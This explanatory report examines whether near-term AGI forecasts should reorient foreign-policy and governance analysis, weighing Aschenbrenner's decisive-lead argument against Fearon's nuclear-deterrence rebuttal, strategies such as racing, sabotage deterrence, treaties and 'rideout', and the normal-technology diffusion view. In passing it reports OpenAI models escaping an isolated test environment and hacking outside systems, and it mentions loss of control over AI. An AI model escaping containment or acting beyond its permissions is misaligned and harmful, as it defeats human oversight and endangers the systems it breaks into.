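# Should short AGI timelines reorient geopolitical and governance analysis?

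## What is the dispute about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The heads of several leading AI companies have predicted that it will arrive within about five years. Since late 2022, foreign policy and technology governance analysts have disagreed about how such predictions should affect their work. Some think that if AGI is so close, events at a handful of companies will matter more than most of what governments do to build national industries, and that analysts should reorganise their work around those companies. Others expect AI to change the world gradually, as firms and public agencies learn to use it and governments set the terms. They want analysts to keep most of their attention on effects that are already visible or soon will be.

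The disagreement has practical consequences for how governments assign staff. Suppose a foreign ministry in a mid-sized European country has ten analysts for everything connected with AI. Its head of planning must decide how many of them should track what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their few rivals are training, how well they guard it, and what they have agreed with Washington. The rest will follow chips, energy, labour markets and regulation. If she assigns eight people to the companies and AGI turns out to be twenty years away, the ministry will have spent years following model releases while neighbouring countries negotiated the power contracts and wrote the rules. If she assigns one and AGI arrives in 2029, the minister may first learn of it from the press. A few of the ten posts are useful either way, such as those covering chips, which are needed both to train new models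 and to run existing ones. Teachers at Aalborg University put a similar choice to their students about Denmark. If AI is a normal technology, the country can mostly adapt its existing regulation, but if AI is exceptional, Denmark may need entirely new institutions.

### The vocabulary

Definitions of AGI differ enough to cause disagreement by themselves. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, found them "all over the map", from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd's introduction to work at the American research organisation RAND, defines AGI as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, mentions a stricter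 definition, under which one system can perform all economically valuable tasks. A system that drafts contracts and searches case law, but cannot judge which argument will persuade a particular court, might meet the looser definition but not the stricter one. Two forecasters who expect the same machine in 2029 could therefore give different dates for AGI. *Strong AGI* is a useful name for the far end of the range, meaning AI that learns, adapts, acts alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans, at nearly every task, faster and more cheaply.

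Analysts can avoid the problem of defining AGI by describing a specific capability instead. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans. Such a model might upset the balance between cyber attack and cyber defence, whether or not it counts as AGI.

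*Transformative AI* is AI whose effects on the world are comparable to those of the industrial revolution, whatever its design. AGI, by contrast, refers to a kind of machine. The difference causes confusion when people discuss *timelines*, their estimates of when AI will reach some such point. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses the word for the time until AI has truly transformative effects, while many other people use it for the time until AGI exists. Having short timelines normally means thinking AGI or transformative AI is likely within about five years. This can be a forecast about engineering or a much bolder one about engineering, economics and politics together, and readers often have to work out which.

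A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who writes about AI and geopolitics, counts only three in his paper *The Delhi Gap*. Most *middle powers*, the advanced economies other than the United States and China, have none. They do have *industrial policy*, meaning government action to build up chosen industries, for example by subsidy, procurement, public computing facilities or trade rules. Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) describe policy conversations across Europe and Asia that centre on "AI sovereignty", a loose term for avoiding dependence that others could use as economic leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* advises concentrating on critical and regulated uses such as transport, health care and telecommunications. The ministry's seven or eight other analysts would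 spend much of their week on plans of this kind.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through an economy, including the reorganisation that makes the technology useful. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish it from invention, innovation and adoption, which people often confuse with it. A company's training of a new kind of language model is invention, which is what most AI news covers. A software firm's work to turn that model into a tool for writing hospital discharge letters is what they call innovation, and one hospital's decision to use the tool is adoption. Diffusion is the broader social process through which more and more hospitals start using it, and it may involve rewriting job descriptions and settling who is liable for a wrong letter.

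*Mundane impacts* are effects of AI at or near its present capability that arrive through ordinary adoption, such as changes in jobs, public services, surveillance and fraud. "Mundane" refers only to how an effect arrives, so a mundane impact can be large. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, lists other things that are normal by historical standards: railway and oil monopolies that governments had to break up or restrain, the engine that displaced farm workers, and the dangerous early years of meatpacking and coal mining. A legal scholar reviewing *AI as Normal Technology* for Jotwell names misinformation, deepfakes, labour displacement and environmental damage as harms of existing AI. Any one of these could destabilise a neighbouring government without a frontier developer releasing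 anything new, so an analyst who expects only mundane impacts still has many risks to study.

### Three claims that travel together

People who want analysts to reorient often argue as though one belief settled the matter. Their position contains three:

- **The date claim:** AGI is near.
- **The power claim:** AGI would quickly become economic and military power.
- **The priority claim:** analysts should therefore change what they work on now.

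An argument can move from a predicted date for AGI to a claim about geopolitical power in a couple of sentences. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal reports that many laboratory leaders believe models will keep improving predictably with size, data and computing power. If that holds, he writes, AI that surpasses humans in every field could come in three to five years, and it would transform geopolitics. Others make this argument without stating the condition.

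Narayanan and Kapoor reject the power claim regardless of when AGI arrives. They argue that AI's effects will be slow because diffusion is slow, and that this holds even if progress in AI methods speeds up arbitrarily. In a follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they add that a company's announcement of AGI would not be "an actionable event" for businesses or policymakers. On this view, the head of planning could accept the forecasts of short timelines without reassigning her ten analysts.

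The power claim also covers both AI's economic effects and its security risks, and the difference between them matters a good deal to a foreign ministry. Thompson accepts that AI's effects on employment and growth have so far been ordinary, but thinks its cyber and biological risks are not. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, writing that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. Their confidence about misuse therefore rests on a separate argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability and how well societies can prepare. So a ministry convinced that AI will take decades to change the economy would still want to know how much the newest models could help someone attack a power grid.

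Someone can accept that AGI will arrive soon and be powerful, yet still resist the change of priorities. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that the right actions are mostly the same whenever AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) raises a different objection. It separates the probability of a timeline from its *leverage*, meaning how much good a given effort does if that timeline turns out to be right. A small ministry might think AGI by 2029 is more likely than not, but that it can do almost nothing about AGI arriving that early. It would then have reason to work on slower timelines, in which a team of ten could still accomplish something.

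It is also common to doubt that AGI is near and still want governments to prepare for it. Mitre and Predd call timelines uncertain and treat AGI only as a technically credible possibility, but they want the US government to prepare so that it has ideas ready if AGI does arrive. *AI National Security Scenarios* reports a similar finding from participants at a Canadian workshop, that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI within five years. Both arguments require only that short timelines be likely enough to plan for, so critics do not answer them by replying that AGI is probably further off.

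People who accept all three claims can still disagree about which countries to study. AI policy specialists conventionally hold that American and perhaps Chinese policy matters most. Leicht grants that governments where AI is built have outsized influence, but he argues in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that countries without frontier developers will do much to decide how advanced AI affects people's lives. He therefore sees taking AGI seriously as a reason to study middle powers more.

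### How the argument developed

*AGI timelines in governance* (Campos, 2022) was an early systematic treatment of the question, published on 18 December 2022, less than three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Campos wrote it in response to Brundage, for readers already worried about AI safety. He favoured work with the companies already trying to build AGI if it arrived before 2030, and work with national governments and researchers in China if it arrived later. He put a probability on each judgement.

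A year later RAND began its initiative on the geopolitics of AGI. The subject reached a much wider public in June 2024, when Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He predicted that AI systems would then take over AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. This is an *intelligence explosion*, a very rapid rise in capability driven by *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build better successors with little or no human work. He argued that the resulting systems would give their owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Campos also took short timelines seriously, but he thought an early AGI would leave national policy too little time to matter much, and he pointed his readers to the companies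 instead. Within two months of Aschenbrenner's publication, Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that his date rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

People now cite two texts from April 2025 as the poles of the debate. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which an invented company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research until, during 2027, the AI outclasses all humans at all tasks. That November they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the *normal-technology view*, on which AI will transform society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They called this a median outcome and said they were uncertain. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI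 2027*, responded with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, starting with the claim that AI will diffuse slowly.

Think tanks took differing positions on the question through 2025. RAND published Mitre's testimony in March and, in April, a more guarded commentary, *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important as What It Can* (2025), which warned that AI investment could destabilise countries either by succeeding too fast or by failing and bursting a bubble. In July the Center for a New American Security republished a commentary, *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), that praised the White House for leaving the term out of its AI Action Plan and called for attention to deployment and adoption instead. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu argued similarly in the *New York Times*, and Programmable Mutter's *The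 twilight of tech unilateralism* links their article to a wider change in how Americans were thinking about technology and power. In September RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House published a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.

In 2026 the argument turned to particular decisions. At the Delhi AI summit, Leicht saw most of the world discussing how to use AI, and a minority, in which he placed himself, convinced that the great powers were the only players that mattered and that most of AI's impact would come from systems not yet built. In May, Thompson suggested that the most urgent disputes over AI policy depend on whether AI is "normal". In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into outside systems. The Center for a New American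 Security, which a year earlier had told Washington to stop obsessing, then published a piece by Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan urging it not to ignore this warning shot.

### Who stands where, and what they stand to gain

Frontier developers have the most obvious interest in the claim that AGI is near. *AI 2027* notes that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that these companies' valuations rest partly on such promises, and that a reputation for leading the field helps them win customers and hire. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* goes further, arguing that the promise of AGI skews unrelated debates about how AI affects society. A contributor to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* also sees AGI talk as a distraction from present issues. AI Now campaigns against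 the concentration of power in technology companies, so it has its own reasons to want attention on the present. These interests don't show whether the forecasts are right, since a company can profit from a prediction whether or not it is true.

Some of the outside forecasters have a financial or professional stake in the outcome. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) describes Aschenbrenner as a former member of an OpenAI safety team who had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Kokotajlo also came from OpenAI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his group included Jonas Vollmer of Macroscopic Ventures, which had invested early in Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor hold academic posts, and Kapoor is also a fellow at Mozilla. Their stake is mostly reputational. They ran a newsletter named AI Snake Oil that promised to debunk AI hype, and a sudden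 economic upheaval would embarrass them as much as an uneventful 2030 would embarrass the forecasters who expect AGI soon.

RAND now has a *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, which has run hundreds of simulations of AI-driven crises for officials and executives. It funds the work from operating income and philanthropic gifts and states that donors have no influence over its findings. A centre devoted to AGI has some reason to keep finding AGI important, although RAND has also published the cautious view. According to Reed, Leicht wants a group of allied democracies to spend about $500 billion over four years on their own frontier models, a policy that is very hard to justify unless the power claim is true.

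## Why would AGI within a few years change what matters in geopolitics?

People who want a foreign ministry to reorganise around AGI usually get from a near date to a change of priorities in five steps:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research.
2. The leading developer's systems then improve faster than rivals can copy them.
3. The leader's government turns that lead into military, cyber and economic power.
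4. Outsiders lose their chance to influence the outcome early, possibly before the public knows that AGI exists.
5. Policies that take many years to pay off therefore lose most of their value.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so small doubts add up quickly. Someone who gives every step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a one-in-three chance. That is more than enough to justify planning, but not enough to justify assigning all ten of the ministry's analysts to cover a handful of companies.

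### How would automated research produce a lead?

In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that if automated researchers fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, effective computing power would grow by five or more orders of magnitude. Better methods would let each chip do the work that took at least 100,000 chips before. He compares this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or from a preschooler to a smart high-school student, but starting from systems already as good as expert AI researchers. The result would be *superintelligence*, AI vastly smarter than humans.

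AI can fit ten years of research into one only if it speeds up nearly all of the work, not only the programming. Even if machines do everything else instantly, the tasks that still run at the old speed must originally have taken no more than a tenth of the time. Experiments are likely to slow research down because a laboratory has a limited number of chips to run them on. Aschenbrenner lists this bottleneck, along with the need for people at some stages and the tendency of progress to get harder, and judges that none of them would definitively slow things down. A developer's figure for the share of research that AI already does can't establish whether AI can achieve this speedup unless it covers the slowest parts.

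Fast progress would widen the capability gap between leader and follower without lengthening the leader's head start. If an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese one when automated research makes progress ten times as fast, then by the time the Chinese developer reaches the same point, the American one will have made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. The Chinese developer then speeds up too, so the gap stops widening unless the pace is still rising, and it closes once the leader runs into limits. A government that wants to benefit from the gap has to use it while it is large.

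The follower can also catch up by copying. In another *Situational Awareness* chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner says that someone could convey the algorithmic recipe for a leading model in a one-hour call, and that weak security made it trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories. If a spy stole a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, China would not need to train its own. He also thought in 2024 that China could make good enough chips and would probably build power stations faster than the United States. If all this is right, the American lead on which the rest of his argument depends would not last. He therefore forecasts a US lead only if the companies lock down their laboratories very soon.

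### How would a lead become power?

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how decisive a technological lead can be. By his account, the American-led coalition had roughly as many troops and tanks as Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would make a century's worth of progress in military technology in less than a decade. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he thinks a lead of "mere months" might be enough.

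The comparison leaves out that the coalition's lead came from decades of building those weapons and training people to use them. A developer a few months ahead has, at first, only software and designs. Its government would have to turn these into equipment and trained forces before rivals caught up or found a counter. Otherwise it would need a form of attack that requires little equipment, most obviously hacking.

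*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what the United States and China could do with it. It concludes that neither would automatically become dominant. To give a country an advantage, AGI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it could not. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the two countries: economic growth, influence over the information people see, new military capabilities, large-scale loss of control over AI systems, and the political effects of these changes. Several of these could weaken the country that gets AGI first, for example if its government lost control of its AI systems or if voters turned on the government after mass layoffs.

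Mitre's testimony, which draws on his paper with Predd, names five "hard national security problems", which depend to very different degrees on someone having a lead in AGI. One of them, wonder weapons, requires someone to be well ahead. An example is a cyber capability so good that its owner could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate with cyberattacks. Another is a systemic shift in military power, for instance in how easily forces can hide from sensors. Here, Mitre says, adopting a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it first. The other three don't require a lead, so a ministry that rejects the idea of a decisive lead would still have to deal with them: AGI might coach an amateur through making a dangerous weapon, it might act outside anyone's control, and governments might start a war out of fear of what a rival was about to build.

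### Why might the chance to influence events end early?

If AI research speeds up this much, governments will have less time for each decision. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world would face a series of major choices much faster than its institutions can handle, with little room for extended deliberation or trial and error. Some of these choices, such as agreements to share power after AGI, would have to come before aligned superintelligence (systems that do what people intend) could help. On this account, a ministry that waits for proof will be too late to influence important decisions.

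This is a reason to act now only if two further conditions hold. Early decisions must be so hard to reverse that a country that takes no part in them cannot repair the damage later. The ministry must also be able to influence those decisions, which is far from obvious for a country with no frontier developer.

*America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) makes a case for early preparation that does not depend on most of these conditions. Chorev and Predd note that the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upended an American president's foreign policy. Officials could see many of the underlying forces beforehand but had mostly not planned for the most difficult forms those forces might take. Chorev and Predd want leaders to be ready to adapt to AI events that could come this decade, whether or not they are optimistic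 about the technology. Despite the title, they propose only contingency plans and some practical steps, which the ministry could carry out without abandoning its work on energy or labour markets.

The claim that slow policies lose most of their value requires much stronger assumptions. Suppose a ministry is considering a research institute for chip design that would start producing benefits in 2036. If the ministry sees a 50% chance that AGI will have made the institute pointless by then, the project loses half its expected value, but it may still be better than the alternatives. To conclude that most of the value is gone, the ministry has to be confident both that AGI will come first and that the institute would be of little use afterwards. Some slow projects, such as power stations, would be worth more in a world full of AI, because data centres need electricity whoever owns the models.

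### Could a lead of months be decisive?

The five steps are weakest in the middle, where a modest lead in software becomes mastery over everyone else. Such mastery is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition: enough technological and other advantages to achieve "complete world domination". The paper explains that a race needs a finishing line, and without a decisive advantage there isn't one, just as there isn't one for GDP. If the winner cannot dominate the others, the losers may catch up in time, so losing is much less frightening.

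**Secure nuclear forces** are the most serious obstacle to such an advantage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by the United States. An AGI-driven boom in another country would not change that. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to wrestling, where the stronger side could throw the weaker. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the country that cares more about the outcome can hold off a stronger one.

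To escape this, a country with AGI would need either a first strike that left its enemy unable to retaliate or an almost perfect defence. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could provide both. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

Fearon replies that a disarming strike requires an enormous number of things to go right at the same moment. If an attacker must destroy 200 weapons and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is about 13%. At 99.9% each, it rises to about 82%, which still leaves nearly one chance in five of losing a city or more. The attacker also could not know which figure was right, because nobody can rehearse such a strike at full scale. The defender can build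 decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country, or, as one of Fearon's colleagues suggested, put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

Believers in superintelligence can always answer that it would find methods nobody has thought of. Fearon calls this kind of argument "AGI Calvinball", after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they play. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, no policy could protect against it, and racing to build it would make little sense because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers. Fearon concedes one exception, that an AGI able to control the minds of enemy leaders would defeat his argument, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be a minor worry.

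Fearon's argument covers only states with well-protected nuclear weapons, and most middle powers have no nuclear weapons. They rely on an ally's promise to use its own, and an ally that was unsure of its deterrent might hesitate. Fearon also accepts that a one-sided advantage in cyber operations could greatly strengthen conventional forces for a time, perhaps enough to seize marginal territory, and one case he considers is a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Using an advantage of that size in this way would cause the worst crisis in decades, even though it would fall well short of world domination.

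**Slow physical production** limits what anyone could gain from a lead of a few months. Even with a design for a drone swarm, factories and suppliers have to build it, and a military has to make thousands of decisions about how to use it. Aschenbrenner's main reply is that robots would eventually do this work too, with growth rates in the tens of percent a year. But he says this could take up to a decade, which is too long to help a country with a six-month lead. In the short run, he argues, hacking could shut down a rival's forces before anyone had deployed superintelligence widely. Fearon doubts that this would last, because an attacker who disabled a nuclear power's communications would gain some time but would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The quickest methods therefore have temporary effects, and making those effects permanent requires the same slow physical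 work.

Copying would shorten the lead further. CNAS recommends that the US government prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a country in second place can catch up. The best counterargument is that a leader who saw the danger would guard its systems far more tightly than companies did in 2024. That might prevent theft, but it would not stop a rival from finding the same methods independently.

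Nobody has data on this, and both Aschenbrenner and Fearon argue from analogy. Fearon's argument is stronger because Aschenbrenner's scenario requires several unproven technologies to work together the first time, within months, against opponents who know that an attack may be coming. If the lead were several years and robot factories were already running, Fearon's argument would look weaker, more so for conventional forces than for nuclear ones.

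Leaders might still act on Aschenbrenner's view. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. A president who wrongly thought that a rival was months from invulnerability might order an attack on its data centres. Mueller adds that China's leaders may not see things that way, and could be content to let the Americans build AGI first, steal the results and put them to better use. An analyst who wants to know whether AGI will cause a war therefore has to study what officials in Washington and Beijing believe about it, even if they are wrong.

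### Which policy follows from short timelines?

People who agree that AGI is close have proposed at least four incompatible policies.

**Racing to win** is the best-known strategy. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a large lead partly for safety. He argues that with a two-year lead, it could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control, but that it would not risk this with a lead of only two months. In his plan, once its victory was clear, the United States would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference in return for rules against proliferation.

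Aschenbrenner's outlook, which he calls "AGI realism", is open to objections that have nothing to do with computing. Better technology does not win wars in which the stronger side has limited aims and limited patience. The United States had overwhelming superiority in Afghanistan, but it left in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. A country that openly seeks dominance also gives others a reason to combine against it, and some of its allies may join them. And if the United States treats all AI progress as a security threat, China is likely to do the same. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think the two countries were racing to AGI yet, and they warn that if one side races, the other is more likely to race too. Mitre said in a RAND interview that a new Manhattan Project might spur China on, but he also worried that a moratorium might let China or another country pull ahead.

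Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to show how two governments could end up in a contest that harms them both. He begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In his version, mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but the stable outcome is mutual sabotage. The table below illustrates this with numbers from a similar game in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's paper. Only the ranking of the numbers matters. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese.

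| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is better either way, and China faces the same payoffs, so both sabotage and get 2 when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes the contest worse. The result for repeated rounds is unusual, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. Repetition may help less when one side could win outright and end the game.

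Root also argues that shared dangers such as misuse, loss of control or proliferation could make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose that any sabotage also raises the risk of a disaster, and that this lowers both countries' payoffs in the table by 2 points. Sabotaging a cooperative partner now yields 2, while cooperating still yields 3, so neither side has a reason to cheat if it trusts the other. But a country that cooperates while the other sabotages gets −2, so two suspicious governments would still choose sabotage and end up with 0 each. For cooperation to hold, each government would have to believe that the danger is real and that the other believes it too.

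**Deterrence by threatened sabotage** would use the same threat to keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by secretly spoiling training runs or, at the extreme, physically damaging data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. As with nuclear deterrence, the policy succeeds only if nobody has to carry out the threat.

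A RAND researcher objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could strike hard enough without using nuclear weapons. It is also hard to know when to act, because a bid for AI dominance might look just like a large commercial training run, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Mueller notes that a victim may be unable to tell who carried out a covert attack, which makes such attacks hard to deter by threatening retaliation. A government might also suspect sabotage whenever an important training run failed.

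Under **negotiated restraint**, governments would agree on limits and check that others keep them. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He points out that when the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could gain a decisive advantage through a secret crash programme. This objection, like his case for racing, rests on the doubtful assumption that a short lead matters that much. If it matters less than he thinks, cheating gains less and a treaty becomes easier to keep.

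Checking compliance would still be hard. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian systems look alike and inspectors would see too many secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Brundage is more hopeful about frontier systems. Because each chip's speed is limited and few companies make the best ones, inspectors could ask a country to account for most of its computing power, leaving only a small share unexplained. But he notes that earlier arms agreements with strong verification took years to negotiate and carry out. Short AGI timelines make an agreement more urgent but leave less time to reach one. CNAS reports a small first step in May 2026, when the American and Chinese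 leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

Sarah Kreps worries about war but argues that faster and more open progress might be safer than slowing down. She sees the greatest danger in a long period before AGI when each side must guess at the other's capabilities. Brundage, however, thinks speed makes companies cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on the progress being open, but two governments that each feared losing would have strong reasons to hide their capabilities.

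**Riding it out** is the newest of the four. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt, prepare counters to new AI-enabled weapons, and keep its options open, rather than try to win the race or slow it. On RAND's podcast (2026), Mueller compared the task to shooting the rapids, where the current sets the speed and much of the aim is to keep the boat upright. Their model is how the nuclear standoff changed between the 1950s, when each superpower feared a surprise attack, and the late 1960s, when both had arsenals that could survive one. Once leaders knew they could withstand an attack, they no longer had to decide everything immediately.

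Rideout makes sense only if coming second is survivable. Anyone who believes that a lead of months brings world domination will see it as accepting a slow defeat. It also costs money up front, and there is a great deal to protect. Mueller himself warned in 2025 that an attacker can pick whichever data centre or power line the defender has neglected. Frelinger and Mueller concentrate on conflict between states, so a country that adopted their strategy would need other plans for AI that escaped control or helped terrorists. Even so, it is the only one of the four that a middle power could largely carry out alone. The foreign ministry with ten analysts cannot win a race to AGI or threaten anyone's data centres, and it would have at most a small part in a US-China agreement. But it can find out which of its country's power stations, ports and military networks would fail first under much more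 capable cyberattacks, and get them repaired.

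## Why might AI's effects stay gradual even if capabilities rise fast?

The case for reorganising around AGI depends on more capable AI soon changing what its owner can do in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor think many steps separate an AI's capabilities from their effects, and that people and institutions make decisions at every step. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a companion to their original essay, they argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. If they are right, a foreign ministry has more time to act, and more places to intervene, than a forecast of AGI in 2029 suggests.

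### How does a new capability reach the rest of society?

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the familiar sequence of invention, innovation and diffusion by splitting the last part in two. Individuals first learn to use a product, and then organisations and laws change to suit it. Narayanan laid out the resulting four stages for a World Bank conference in slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay:

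| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials comparing people with and without the tool | Last-mile engineering, unreliable output |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
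| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

Even the first stage depends partly on the outside world. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. He thinks self-driving cars took decades because adoption and innovation depended on each other. Developers needed cars on real roads to discover what went wrong, but could put only a few there until the cars were safe. Slow adoption can therefore delay improvements in the technology as well as its benefits.

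Turning a model into a product is also difficult, partly because a high test score doesn't show that the model can do a job. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, observes that the tasks easiest to turn into benchmarks tend to be least like professional work. A language model can pass the bar exam, but a lawyer also has to find out what the client wants, which facts the other side will dispute and what a particular judge will tolerate, and much of that never appears in a test question.

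Companies can now release a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight. The guide calls this deployment and distinguishes it from diffusion, which depends on how many people use the feature, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The guide also plausibly explains why adoption feels so fast. People came to the internet gradually as computers and connections got cheaper, and they learned along the way. With AI, everyone has to decide whether to use each new feature as soon as they hear of it, even if they usually decide not to.

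Adaptation is often the slowest stage because many people have to agree. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building and the work to suit, which took decades. Such changes may also never happen. The guide's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious harm of failing to modernise.

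### What do mistakes cost?

Narayanan and Kapoor treat highly consequential tasks separately from other tasks, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. Hospitals, for example, have good reason to adopt AI slowly, because a bad medical prediction can kill someone.

A hospital may also find that a tool is much less useful than its accuracy suggests. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of the Epic Sepsis Model, software meant to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When the researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests, the model did no better than chance. It may have been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered, and a warning is of little use by then. The model is a narrow predictor from before the present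 generation of AI, so the result isn't evidence of what current systems can do. But it shows why a careful hospital would first test a tool on its own patients, which takes time.

*Capability* is what a system can do, and *reliability* is how consistently it does it. Suppose a hospital uses AI to write 50,000 discharge letters a year and 98% of them are correct. Staff have to read all 50,000 because nobody knows which 1,000 are wrong. If the system improves to 99.9%, only 50 are wrong, and the hospital might decide to check just a sample. Most of the savings come from that decision. Inadequate reliability can therefore delay adoption for years, and adoption can then speed up quite suddenly when reliability improves, so the process may not be smooth at every stage.

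Users often can't tell in advance where AI will make errors. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* discusses a paper by the economist Joshua Gans, who treats this as an information problem. A lawyer wants to know whether AI will get a particular contract right, but she sees only an average score across many tasks. Gans adds that users run into more errors than the average implies because of the *inspection paradox*. Someone who reaches a bus stop at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one. Similarly, people tend to bring AI the questions that fall into the larger gaps in its knowledge.

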